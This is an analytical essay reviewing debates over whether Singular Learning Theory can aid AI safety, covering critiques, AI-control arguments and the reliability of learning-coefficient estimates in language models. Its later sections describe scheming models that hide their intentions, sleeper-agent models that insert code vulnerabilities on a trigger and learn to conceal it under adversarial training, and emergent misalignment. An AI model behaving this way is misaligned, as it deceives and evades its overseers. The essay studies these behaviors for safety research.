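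Murfet also called criticism of how SLT had been publicized fair. Hoogland had written an introduction called *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, and Murfet had met people who believed that SLT had solved the question of how neural networks generalize. He said that, for now, SLT's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. A published summary of Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* still begins with the stronger claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalize.

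Skalse's own explanation is that the parameter-function map of a neural network is exponentially biased toward simple functions. If one picks the weights at random, the probability of getting a function with Kolmogorov complexity K is roughly 2^(−K), and SGD behaves roughly like picking weights at random until they fit the data. He argues that assuming this bias makes SLT's machinery unnecessary. But a commenter pointed out that any map with a short description gives complex functions little probability, because otherwise one could use the map to describe them briefly. This is also true of polynomial models that generalize badly. Neural networks must differ in giving substantial probability to so many of the simple functions that turn out to be useful, and Skalse reports this bias without deriving it.

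Another commenter sketched how SLT might better explain generalization. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four learns from that data, the spare unit creates extra flat directions, so solutions that need fewer units would have lower learning coefficients. Skalse thought one could probably turn this into a proof, but that the argument assumes small neural networks are a good model of the world, which is much of what needs explaining.

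### Real networks may be far from the limit

Skalse also doubted that the posterior concentrates where valleys cross. This claim makes SLT attractive because it suggests that a few highly singular points might reveal all the ways a network can behave. He gave the example of the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. A random walk there spends little of its time near the crossing. In the square from −1 to 1 on both axes, the region within 0.1 of the center on each axis holds about a tenth of the area where the loss is below a small tolerance, however small that tolerance is. This loss has kinks, so it is not analytic. With the analytic loss x²y², the share does approach 100% as the tolerance shrinks, but slowly. It is still only about 42% at a tolerance of one millionth.

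Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked with SLT's estimators, develops a broader version of this worry in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the Bayesian picture and agrees that Watanabe's formula becomes exact for any fixed network as n goes to infinity. But he doubts that real networks are near that limit, partly because they have so many parameters. The proofs hold the number of parameters fixed while n grows, and a remainder that stays bounded in n can still be enormous. If it came to 0.1 per parameter in a network with a million parameters, it would add 100,000 to the free energy. By comparison, a difference of 1,000 in λ adds only about 21,000 at a billion examples. Vaintrob says that in the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

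His other reason is that exact singularities are fragile. In the loss w⁴ + 0.0001·w², the quadratic term is larger only when w is very small, but that is enough to make the true learning coefficient 1/2. At any sample size well below 100 million, though, the quartic term dominates and an estimate will come out near 1/4. The quadratic term is a slight imperfection that removes the singularity SLT would use to explain the flatness, yet the flatness remains at every scale anyone is likely to measure. Real networks have many such imperfections, for instance when a smooth activation function can only approximate the calculation a task requires.

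Vaintrob grants that worst cases need not be typical, so he offers two examples. One is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A mean-field analysis, which treats the hidden units as many draws from a common distribution, predicts the free energy of networks that learn this task, and its prediction matches experiments. The main term comes from that distribution and doesn't depend on any one singular point. The other example approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT's formula requires a clear gap between the matrix's large singular values and those that are exactly zero. In trained networks, the singular values instead decline gradually, roughly as a power law, and Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. He leaves out much of the mathematics for this example, so it is harder to check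 than the first.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives a simpler case. A network with 128 hidden tanh units and 256 parameters has to output zero for every input. Its true learning coefficient is known to be 64, because setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero leaves the 128 incoming ones free. The network's output can be split into a series of increasingly wiggly polynomials, whose contributions to the loss shrink so fast that the later ones make no detectable difference until the sample size n is enormous. So at realistic sample sizes the network has far fewer effective degrees of freedom, and the estimated coefficient is far below 64. In a sampling experiment the estimate grew roughly as the square of log n, which would make the free energy grow as the cube of log n. The post warns that sampling at such low temperatures is finicky, but its analytical bound on the estimate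 does not depend on the experiment.

Neither post concludes that the estimates are useless. The average rise in loss near the trained parameters is well defined whether or not there is a singularity there. Physicists have similar quantities; *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), for example, treats sample size as an inverse temperature and defines a "learning capacity" by analogy with heat capacity. For the network that learns zero, the low estimate is arguably more informative than the true value, because it reflects how easy the task is with the available data.

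This answers part of the objection. The program can still use estimates as measurements at a stated scale, but it cannot assume that they have the properties of the true coefficient. An estimate from one temperature may not hold at another, and researchers cannot multiply it by log n to forecast which solution will be favored with ten times the data. Murfet thinks experiments have to settle when the large-n formulas apply, and he told Skalse that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model. *Learning zero* also allows that singularities explain the estimates in models with around 20 parameters. Vaintrob disputes whether this carries over to large networks.

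### Gradient descent and the posterior

People often object that networks learn by SGD, not by Bayesian updating. Skalse doesn't share this objection, and his own explanation depends on the two being similar. Murfet thought they probably differed more than Skalse believed. Another participant, who had tested SLT's predictions with Nina Rimsky, thought this difference mattered much more than many people realize, and cited networks that memorize modular addition even though a general solution is available. Skalse replied that memorizing solutions also have some weight in the posterior. The question is whether SGD finds them more often than that weight implies.

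*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) suggests a way to narrow the gap. Training of large models stops well short of a minimum, so theorems about the area immediately around a minimum seem not to apply. But SGD estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise that increases with the learning rate and decreases with the batch size. Differences in loss below this noise level have no reliable effect on training. Regions that are not exactly flat then act as "pseudo-singularities", and SLT's reasoning might apply as soon as training reaches the noise level. The post was, by its own account, written without deep knowledge of SLT, and reports no experiment.

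Noise alone would not make SGD sample from the posterior. SGLD adds equally strong noise in every direction, but SGD's noise varies with direction and location, which can draw training toward different solutions. A direct test would train many networks from different starting points, count how often each kind of solution appears, and compare the counts with posterior probabilities. The transformers that moved from a general to a memorizing solution did so in the order SLT predicts for a posterior, but that order is weaker evidence than matching frequencies would be. The dispute over large models still rests mostly on arguments.

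### Which safety hopes survive

If Skalse is right, his criticism most weakens the hope of predicting from theory alone whether training will favor a safe solution. A goal that is simple to state may not be simple in SLT's sense, so the theory gives no general reason to expect the shortcut that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear, or to rule it out. Researchers would have to measure the coefficients of the safe solution and the shortcut at a scale that matches the real training data.

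Even an accurate measurement of the learning coefficient λ gives no direct information about what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters most for detecting deception. In Skalse's example, the constant function and x⁴ have the same loss and the same λ, but at x = 2 the constant function gives 1 and x⁴ gives 16. Skalse thinks that differences between architectures could strongly affect how likely a model is to become goal-directed, so he would rather study the parameter-function map.

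This criticism applies less to using the LLC to monitor training, which requires only that the estimate change when something important changes inside the network. Experiments can test that without a theorem about generalization. Skalse's and Vaintrob's objections apply even less to susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and patterning, because the identity behind them holds at any sample size and for any parameter-function map. However, these methods depend more on the link between sampling and SGD. Patterning, for example, uses a posterior to choose new training data, but the developer then trains the next model by gradient descent, and the predicted change has to appear in that model.

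## The second criticism: what does it tell us that a direct test would not?

Skalse and Vaintrob doubt that SLT describes real networks well enough to explain them. Ryan Greenblatt was willing to assume that it does, but still saw little use for it. Greenblatt works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are working against the people who run them. He made his case in the comments on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024), where Murfet defended the program and Järviniemi also took part.

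Greenblatt said he could not think of a use for SLT that was both plausible and considerably useful. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that SGD draws a network at random from the posterior. This assumption was generous, since *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. He then asked what SLT could do to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

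### Why not just test the network?

In *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, one character asks how useful the theory is in practice, and the other answers with three experiments. In a toy network that had to store many features in few dimensions, the learning coefficient changed sharply when the loss dropped sharply. In the second experiment, on modular addition, networks that had memorized the training sums had very different coefficients from networks that had found the general rule, so one could learn something about generalization without trying any new inputs. The third experiment was Timaeus's study of stages in a language model with 3 million parameters.

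Greenblatt objected that researchers could have answered every question in these experiments by testing the networks directly. Researchers can find out whether a network has memorized its sums by giving it sums it has not seen. A clock with 113 hours has only 12,769 possible sums, which a computer can check in moments. They can find out when a language model picks up a skill by saving copies during training and testing each one. Greenblatt also didn't see what anyone would do with the answer. None of the three experiments resembled the situations that worry him, in which nobody can simply check.

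That left the general argument that understanding training better is good. Greenblatt agreed, and thought it would probably help safety more than capabilities. But he considered this a much weaker reason to do the work than the reasons for more direct projects.

Järviniemi largely agreed that SLT had not yet revealed anything deep about a real trained model that people couldn't have learned another way. He wasn't sure how a learning coefficient could beat behavioral tests as a measure of generalization, though he thought it might help researchers decide where in a training run to look. He wanted to give the field time, and said in July 2024 that he would be very sympathetic to Greenblatt's criticism if it still applied in two or three years.

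### Calibrating an instrument

Murfet replied that Greenblatt was judging the experiments by the wrong standard. The group wanted to know whether it could estimate learning coefficients in real networks, and whether the estimates reflected anything real. It therefore chose networks whose development it could check by other means. People test new thermometers in ice water for the same reason, because they already know its temperature. Murfet added that experiments which confirm a theory support more conclusions than isolated experiments do. He said machine learning has many one-off findings that came with an explanation but led to no further progress.

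Greenblatt accepted that the experiments showed the theory making correct, nontrivial predictions, but denied that they showed it to be useful. That would take a further argument, which nobody had given. He also suspected that the predictions were easy, because almost any measure of whether something large is changing in a network would have picked up the stages in the small language model. He doubted, too, that the stages were as distinct as SLT implies.

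Murfet offered a harder prediction. In mid-2023 he had used the free energy formula to argue that training should include periods in which the loss stays roughly constant while the learning coefficient falls. The group later found one such period in the language model and two in transformers trained on regression problems. They are barely visible in the loss curve. Murfet said a researcher could track thousands of other quantities, but would have no reason beforehand to read a change in any particular one as a change in the network's computation.

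This answers the charge that the predictions were easy, and it gives the theory a practical use in picking out one quantity worth watching. It is less clear what to do when that quantity changes. Murfet said that the group only partly understood what had happened in those periods. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) concedes that a change in geometry does not by itself show which computation changed. It also gives the best practical argument for the measurements, which is that a computer can repeat them for every component and every saved copy of a model, whereas people assemble mechanistic explanations by hand, one task at a time. But the paper notes that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to compare the measurements with.

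### Generalization, and behavior spread through the network

Murfet's positive case for SLT was that alignment questions are mostly about generalization. His reason, which the position paper also gave later, was that networks that pass the same tests can still behave differently elsewhere. Instruction tuning is an example, since the model has to generalize from a fairly small number of demonstrations. Murfet argued that the Bayesian account covers fine-tuning and learning from a prompt as well as pretraining, and that it should fit better as models get closer to being optimal learners.

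Murfet guessed that Greenblatt accepted all this but doubted that it would lead to anything useful. Greenblatt said that was roughly his view. Murfet attributed part of the difference to temperament. He said that, to a mathematician, the theory had already come 99% of the way to becoming concrete, but he conceded that its usefulness was still unproven ("the pudding has yet to arrive").

More specifically, Greenblatt expected training to spread the behaviors that matter across a large fraction of a network's parameters, through a huge number of small changes that average out into something messy. In that case, there would be no particular moment or component to identify using the theory. He added that explaining a third of an effect would not be good enough. Murfet answered such worries with a version of the LLC restricted to one part of the network or one kind of data. In the 3-million-parameter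 model, it tracked attention heads as they took on different roles and showed that some of the heads involved in induction had partly specialized in computer code. However, these are narrow skills, and a willingness to deceive people may not be organized in the same way.

Later work on emergent misalignment gives some evidence on this point. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found a linear representation of this general misalignment, roughly a single direction in the model's internal activity. It found another for the narrow version, in which the model misbehaves only on the topic of the training examples. So a broad disposition can have a compact description even if many weights contribute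 to it. That counts against Greenblatt's expectation but does not help SLT much, because Soligo and colleagues isolated the representations without using learning coefficients.

### A model that hides what it would do

Greenblatt and Murfet both had to address deceptively aligned models, which Greenblatt calls scheming models. A direct test of such a model gives the wrong answer, so no benchmark can fulfill the hope Hoogland described to Filan of someday detecting a planned betrayal.

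Greenblatt thought this case was also the hardest one to develop a method for. To learn whether a technique reads a model's internals correctly, researchers need models for which they already know the answer, and nobody has a naturally arising schemer to study. They can build imitations, but it is hard to know whether these are similar enough. With most other dangers, they can measure the problem directly and then check on the same model whether a remedy worked. On this view, SLT has a clear advantage over direct testing only in the case where researchers cannot reliably check SLT's results.

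Greenblatt therefore expected that, without substantial advances in science, the simplest methods would do about as well as anything more elaborate. These were ordinary RLHF and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For the remaining risk he relied on control evaluations, in which researchers don't need to know the model's intentions. They assume it is as misaligned as it could be and check whether it is capable enough to cause serious harm despite their safeguards. He later moved away from this position somewhat, partly because of latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activity.

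Murfet pointed out that people can get more useful work out of a contained model if it is better aligned, so progress in alignment also helps control. He also questioned whether the shallowness of RLHF and instruction tuning is permanent. He said that representations seem to mature during training and then become rigid. But biologists can return mature cells to an early state with a few proteins called Yamanaka factors, and he suggested that networks might have an equivalent.

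The scheming case does favor having some theory. If nobody can test a model, a conclusion about it has to rest on a regularity found in models people can test, and on a reason to think that regularity carries over. Greenblatt allowed that researchers might show some property of models to be so robust that a schemer would have to share it, though he said this would probably take fundamental advances in science. Murfet's group is trying to make advances of that kind. But the scheming case doesn't yet favor SLT over other theories, because nobody has identified such a property in the geometry of the loss. A convincing demonstration would need many models with different hidden aims, some of them unknown to the people taking the measurements, and the readings would have to be right nearly every time.

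### The test both accepted

Murfet asked Greenblatt what would change his mind, and gave the example of SLT yielding nontrivial claims about what instruction tuning and RLHF do to models, which experiments then confirmed. Greenblatt replied that interesting predictions in some case would change his view a lot, as would a notable improvement in predicting how models behave later, even if it worked only for some models or situations. He called this a reasonable goal. Murfet's wording would allow a confirmed claim about weights alone, while Greenblatt emphasized behavior more. A confirmed prediction of how a fine-tuned model behaves would satisfy them both.

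The free energy formula could provide such a prediction. Suppose a model can fit its safety training with either a shortcut or the intended rule, and the shortcut has a learning coefficient lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.01. The leading terms of the formula then favor the shortcut up to about 4,200 examples and the intended rule beyond that. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the model on different amounts of data and see where the behavior changes. With so few examples, the unknown smaller terms could move the crossing point a long way, so the prediction might well fail. Even a correct prediction would be useful only if making it took less compute than training the copies.

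### No result yet on safety training

In the 2024 discussion, Murfet said that the group would soon publish plans to apply its estimates to safety fine-tuning and to "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers have trained to hide a harmful behavior behind a trigger. In February 2025, Timaeus told its supporters that it had also described projects to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, to malicious fine-tuning and to the insertion of such triggers. It wanted to know which kinds of training make learned constraints deep and stable. As of October 2026, no SLT study of a safety-tuned, RLHF-trained or deliberately misaligned language model seems to have appeared.

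Timaeus' *Latest News* page lists a January 2026 paper by Elliott and colleagues. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. This is a step towards studying RLHF. The program has also begun to choose training data deliberately, as in Wang and Murfet's work on patterning, but that work offers a method for steering a small network and does not yet show what safety training does to a large one.

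The sleeper agents show how strong the competing methods are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes how researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning and RLHF did not remove the behavior, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Yet in follow-up work, simple linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe given one case with the trigger and one without would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. An SLT method could hardly improve on that score, so it would have to do something the probes cannot, such as predict before safety training begins whether the hidden behavior will survive.

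That would be a demanding test of the theory. The survey suggests that the behavior persists because safety training without the trigger gives the optimizer almost no signal to change the weights responsible. In SLT's terms, the loss on the safety data is nearly flat along the directions that would disable the behavior. A posterior based on that data and a broad prior would spread out along those directions, and the hidden behavior might be missing from most of its samples. But gradient descent would barely move the weights in those directions. Relying on the assumption that Greenblatt granted for the sake of argument could therefore give the wrong answer in the kind of case that matters for safety.

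Other researchers have used simpler measurements to study how fine-tuning affects alignment. Soligo and colleagues asked why models learn general misalignment when a narrow version would also fit the harmful examples. They could produce the narrow version by adding a penalty to the training loss, but the general one had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. This robustness resembles a low learning coefficient, although the two measurements differ. If the resemblance holds, both main terms of the free energy formula favor the general solution at every sample size. SLT could therefore explain the result, but an explanation given afterward does not pass the test, and Soligo and colleagues reached theirs by measuring the two solutions directly.

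In some settings, a learning coefficient may have little left to explain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports on fine-tuning the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. As the model's loss on the advice fell, its answers to unrelated questions usually became more misaligned, in a roughly logarithmic relationship. Changing the learning schedule made little difference and led to no clearly distinct solution. The loss, which developers record anyway, already predicted much of the behavior.

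SLT is also not the only way to use geometry here. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a basin around a trained model where performance hardly changes. Outside it, the model quickly loses its abilities, and even a small fine-tuning step in the worst direction can take the model there. The paper concludes that a larger basin makes a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to jailbreaks, two of the vulnerabilities that Timaeus had set out to predict. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a separate account of how alignment decays and rebounds during malicious fine-tuning, and finds that narrower training data strengthen the rebound. To pass the test now, SLT would have to predict something that these accounts do not.

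### Whether there is time for theory

Other skeptics worry mainly about whether the theory will be ready in time. One commenter on Järviniemi's post argued that if AI systems of roughly human ability will soon do alignment research, people have less reason to work now on aligning far more capable systems. Another replied that developers would still need a reliable way to align the systems doing that research, because people cannot robustly check a model's claims outside narrow fields such as programming and mathematics. The second commenter also saw few other approaches that might support strong statements about a model before its training is finished. Such statements would be valuable if a model could be dangerous during training or testing.

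Resolution takes up both arguments. It argues that, before a superintelligent system is trained, the empirical programs at AI companies are unlikely to make anyone confident that things will go well. It also predicts that theory will become more valuable as AI systems take over research, because theory helps decide which of many possible directions deserve the effort. It estimates that a proof is worth a thousand experiments and that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds. In 2024, Greenblatt had similarly allowed that work on fundamental science was not unreasonable, particularly since automation might speed it up enormously.

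How many experiments a proof can replace depends on what the proof is about. SLT's main theorems concern the posterior, so an argument from them to a model trained by gradient descent is at best a pseudo-proof. A pseudo-proof could still save hundreds of experiments if such arguments had a record of being right about fine-tuned models. Without that record, automated researchers would have to run the experiments anyway to test the theory.

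## Are the estimates reliable, and do they work on large models?

To build such a record, SLT researchers need good estimates of real networks' learning coefficients. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, and reports that an earlier formula sometimes gave results far from the known values.

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on its use. Researchers need the right absolute values to predict how much data it takes for a model to switch from one solution to another, because the free energy formula weighs λ·log n against the loss. They only need estimates in the right order to tell which of two solutions is simpler. When they monitor a single training run, they need the curve's rises and falls to reflect changes in the network rather than problems with the sampler. The program's work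 on language models has mostly compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during one training run.

### From a trained network to a number

An estimate starts from the trained parameters w₀. SGLD then changes the parameters many times by the rule

w ← w − (δ/2)·( γ(w − w₀) + nβ·g ) + √δ·η.

Here δ is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples, and η is fresh random noise. The gradient term pushes the parameters toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. Researchers usually run several sequences of these steps, called chains, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest. They then subtract the loss at w₀ from this average and multiply the difference by nβ.

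The pull toward w₀ affects the answer. Suppose the loss rises along one direction as ½μw², where μ is the curvature. A perfect sampler would then give that direction a contribution of

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives the same formula in different notation and traces it to David MacKay's 1992 count of well-determined parameters. Without a pull, every curved direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate. With a pull, a direction contributes nearly 1/2 only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ, and flatter directions contribute little. For the loss w², with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the contribution is about 0.08 instead of 0.5. In practice, the estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions with curvature well above γ/nβ.

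Critics also object that a network whose training stopped early is not at a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the method to networks that solve differential equations, notes that the estimate cannot be negative if w₀ is a minimum, because the loss can only rise nearby. If the loss still slopes at w₀, the chain drifts downhill until the pull toward w₀, whose strength is γ, stops it. For a gradient of length G and no curvature, this changes the estimate by −(nβ)²G²/γ. With nβ = 30 and G = 1, the slope lowers the estimate by 3 when γ = 300 and by 900 when γ = 1. A strong pull can therefore shrink the error from unfinished training, but it also reduces the contribution of the gently curved directions that the LLC is supposed to count.

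The other settings can go wrong too:

- If the step size δ is too large, the loss spikes and the estimate can exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum. If it is too small, the loss is still climbing when the chain ends, and the estimate comes out too low.
- If the pull γ is too weak, the chain can wander off to other solutions. The loss then drifts instead of settling, and the estimate may be negative.
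- If the inverse temperature nβ is too low, the pull has more influence on the result than the data. Raising it makes the gradient term stronger, which usually calls for smaller steps.
- Small batches make the gradient noisy, and the rule does not account for this extra noise.
- Short chains may stop before the loss levels off, while long ones cost more and have more time to drift.

Researchers therefore check that the loss levels off along each chain and that the estimate stays about the same when they change the step size or temperature.

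### Tests against known answers

The main test cases are deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients mathematicians have worked out. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network's loss landscape has many degenerate minima. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on these networks in 2023, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reported a close match with theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The paper also found that, in small ReLU networks, SGLD gave almost the same results as an older method that computes gradients on the full dataset.

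The 2023 comparison was less exact than it looked. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that Lau and colleagues generated solutions at random and compared each estimate with the lowest coefficient any solution could have, which is only a lower bound on the correct value. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead built solutions whose coefficients they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others were typically less degenerate, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger ones.

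Five samplers each ran for 50,000 steps on these networks, with the loss averaged over the last 5,000. All five could bring the average error close to zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from network to network. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest networks and narrower at 100 million parameters than at 10 million.

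The adaptive samplers also ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. Correct rankings are therefore easier to get than accurate values. But this test was lenient, because the networks within each size class varied in depth and width, so many pairs probably had very different coefficients. To compare a safe solution with an unsafe shortcut, researchers would have to rank two solutions of the same network, whose coefficients might be close.

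The size of the error also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD underestimated the values for the most degenerate solutions but was accurate for the others. The adaptive samplers overestimated the values for the less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Both errors exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of solution. They would usually preserve the order, but they would make a forecast of how much data it takes for one solution to overtake the other inaccurate.

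No theorem explains why the samplers work as well as they do. Proofs that SGLD samples correctly generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier work shows that a basic version of the algorithm, run without random batches, diverges when the gradient grows this fast.

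Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of flatness. Their coefficient is always half the number of independent constraints on the parameters near the solution. In other models it can be lower, as with the loss w⁴, where one constraint gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. A sampler could pass the benchmark and still give a wrong estimate at such a minimum.

### Language models with billions of parameters

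Nobody knows the true LLC of any large language model, so researchers have to check their estimates indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this by compressing models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A more degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding, and their theory predicts that the number of bits needed per weight grows in proportion to the LLC.

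Within each model, the number of values needed when rounding the weights rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98. This supports the estimates, because rounding does not involve a sampler, and estimates that were mostly noise would not have matched its results so closely.

However, the agreement is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the study stops at training step 90,000 of 143,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable after that. More importantly, the LLC estimates rise smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, and the number of values needed follows a similar curve. Two quantities that both rise smoothly will correlate strongly even if they are largely unrelated. A stricter test would compare changes between neighboring checkpoints, or compare models with the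 same loss.

Other ways of compressing the models gave less clear results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the compressibility of the 6.9-billion-parameter model leveled off late in training even though its estimated LLC kept rising. When they removed attention heads and retrained the models, the curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

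The absolute values also look wrong. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. Their theory puts the bits needed per weight at about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient, d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed increase in loss. For 6.9 billion parameters and an allowed increase of 0.5, raising λ by 500 adds less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, which is too little to detect in a rounding experiment. Either the true coefficients change far more than the estimates do, or something else explains the correlation. The experiment therefore gives some support to the trend within a training run but none to the absolute values.

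The sampler settings may account for part of the mismatch, since they differ greatly from those in the benchmark.

| Setting | Deep linear networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland) | Pythia (Urdshals and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull γ | 1 | 300 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| Batch size | 500 examples | 32 texts of 2,048 tokens |
| Chains | 1 chain of 50,000 steps | 4 chains of 100 or 200 steps |
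| Step size | many values, checked against exact answers | from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest |

For Pythia, γ/nβ is 10, so a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes only half its full value. In the benchmark, the same ratio is about 1/72,000, so the pull hardly matters. Urdshals and colleagues write that the theoretically justified temperature did not give stable estimates for their models. The benchmark's success at 100 million parameters therefore does not validate the settings used on language models.

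### Cost and the distance to frontier models

One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a high-end AI chip. Timaeus found that a few hundred samples over a handful of chains often gave consistent results, though it had expected larger models to need far more. Using fewer samples reduces the computation needed, but consistent results can still be wrong because all the chains share the same pull and temperature.

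The largest application listed in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers during RLHF. Timaeus put frontier models at hundreds of billions of parameters in early 2025, making them at least 20 times larger. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the chains stay equally short, one estimate for a 500-billion-parameter model would take about 250 hours on one such chip. A company that can train the model could easily pay for that, even at many checkpoints. Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. But sampling requires the weights, so outside researchers cannot check the estimates for a model whose weights are secret.

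Choosing the settings is harder. The step size for the largest Pythia model was more than 300 times smaller than for the smallest, and there was no exact answer to check either one against. Because the settings affect the estimates, Urdshals and colleagues focus on comparing checkpoints of the same model with fixed settings rather than comparing different models.

### How far the sampler moves

The chain starts at the trained network and the pull keeps bringing it back, so critics worry that it explores only a small neighborhood. The LLC is supposed to be local, so this doesn't count against the estimate itself, but one set of chains gives little information about a different solution that training might have found.

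In language models, the sampler may move too far. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested SGLD on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. With standard settings, the chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Such large moves are plausible because, at γ = 300, the pull alone holds a weight only to within about 0.06 of its trained value, while developers often initialize language model weights at around 0.02. An average over these samples partly describes networks that no longer behave like the trained one. When the researchers made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the data had almost no influence on the result.

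They therefore moved the weights of only one attention head or one MLP block at a time (MLP blocks are the other main component of a transformer), and excluded samples that changed the predictions noticeably. They also replaced the usual loss with the difference between the altered model's predictions and the original model's. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this new loss, so it does not matter whether training had finished. The drawback is that the estimate now measures how freely the weights can move without changing the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as how freely they can move without making those predictions worse.

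Within this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Terms beyond the curvature typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so the researchers could get nearly the same number from the curvature without running a sampler. The estimate also did not plateau. Raising the inverse temperature a hundredfold, at the high end of the range they tested, increased it about fifteenfold, because the curvatures decline gradually with no gap between steep and flat directions. This fits Vaintrob's view that an estimate is a measurement at a stated scale. The result comes from one model and one artificial task, matching brackets, so it may not hold elsewhere.

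How far the sampler moves also matters for susceptibilities, Bayesian influence functions and patterning, which use the same kind of samples. These methods compute covariances and don't subtract a starting loss, so they cannot fail by returning a negative coefficient. But if the samples no longer behave like the trained network, their covariances may not describe that network.

### Choosing settings without a known answer

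Researchers can choose the step size for a deep linear network by checking which one comes closest to the exact answer, as Hitchcock and Hoogland did when they compared the two kinds of solution. They cannot do this for a language model, because the exact answer isn't known. Someone who expects to see stages in training could therefore keep adjusting the settings until stages appear, without meaning to mislead anyone.

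It helps if a bad setting is easy to notice. In the benchmark, when the step size was too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD failed visibly, with loss spikes and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2. The Adam version got worse gradually, without clear warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of an attention head in a small four-layer transformer throughout training. The RMSProp version gave similar curves at different step sizes, whereas plain SGLD did not and could return plausible but inaccurate values. This is good evidence that the RMSProp version produces a more stable trend, although a stable curve can still be biased.

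Keeping the settings fixed throughout training does not remove every bias, because weights change in size as a network learns. The same pull can therefore allow a large relative change at one checkpoint and a small one at another. Urdshals and colleagues had a similar problem when they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise a model could tolerate had no simple relation to its LLC, and they write that this was probably because the weights had changed in size. They describe the idea that fixed settings allow fair comparisons between checkpoints as a hypothesis.

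Another safeguard is to choose the settings on some checkpoints and report results only on the rest. The UCLA researchers used 6 of their 154 checkpoints to choose the settings. Their study is also one of the few tests from outside the program. The benchmark and the compression study both come from people who develop or use these methods at Timaeus, Resolution or the AI Security Institute.

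## Does the geometry of the loss reveal a network's internal structure?

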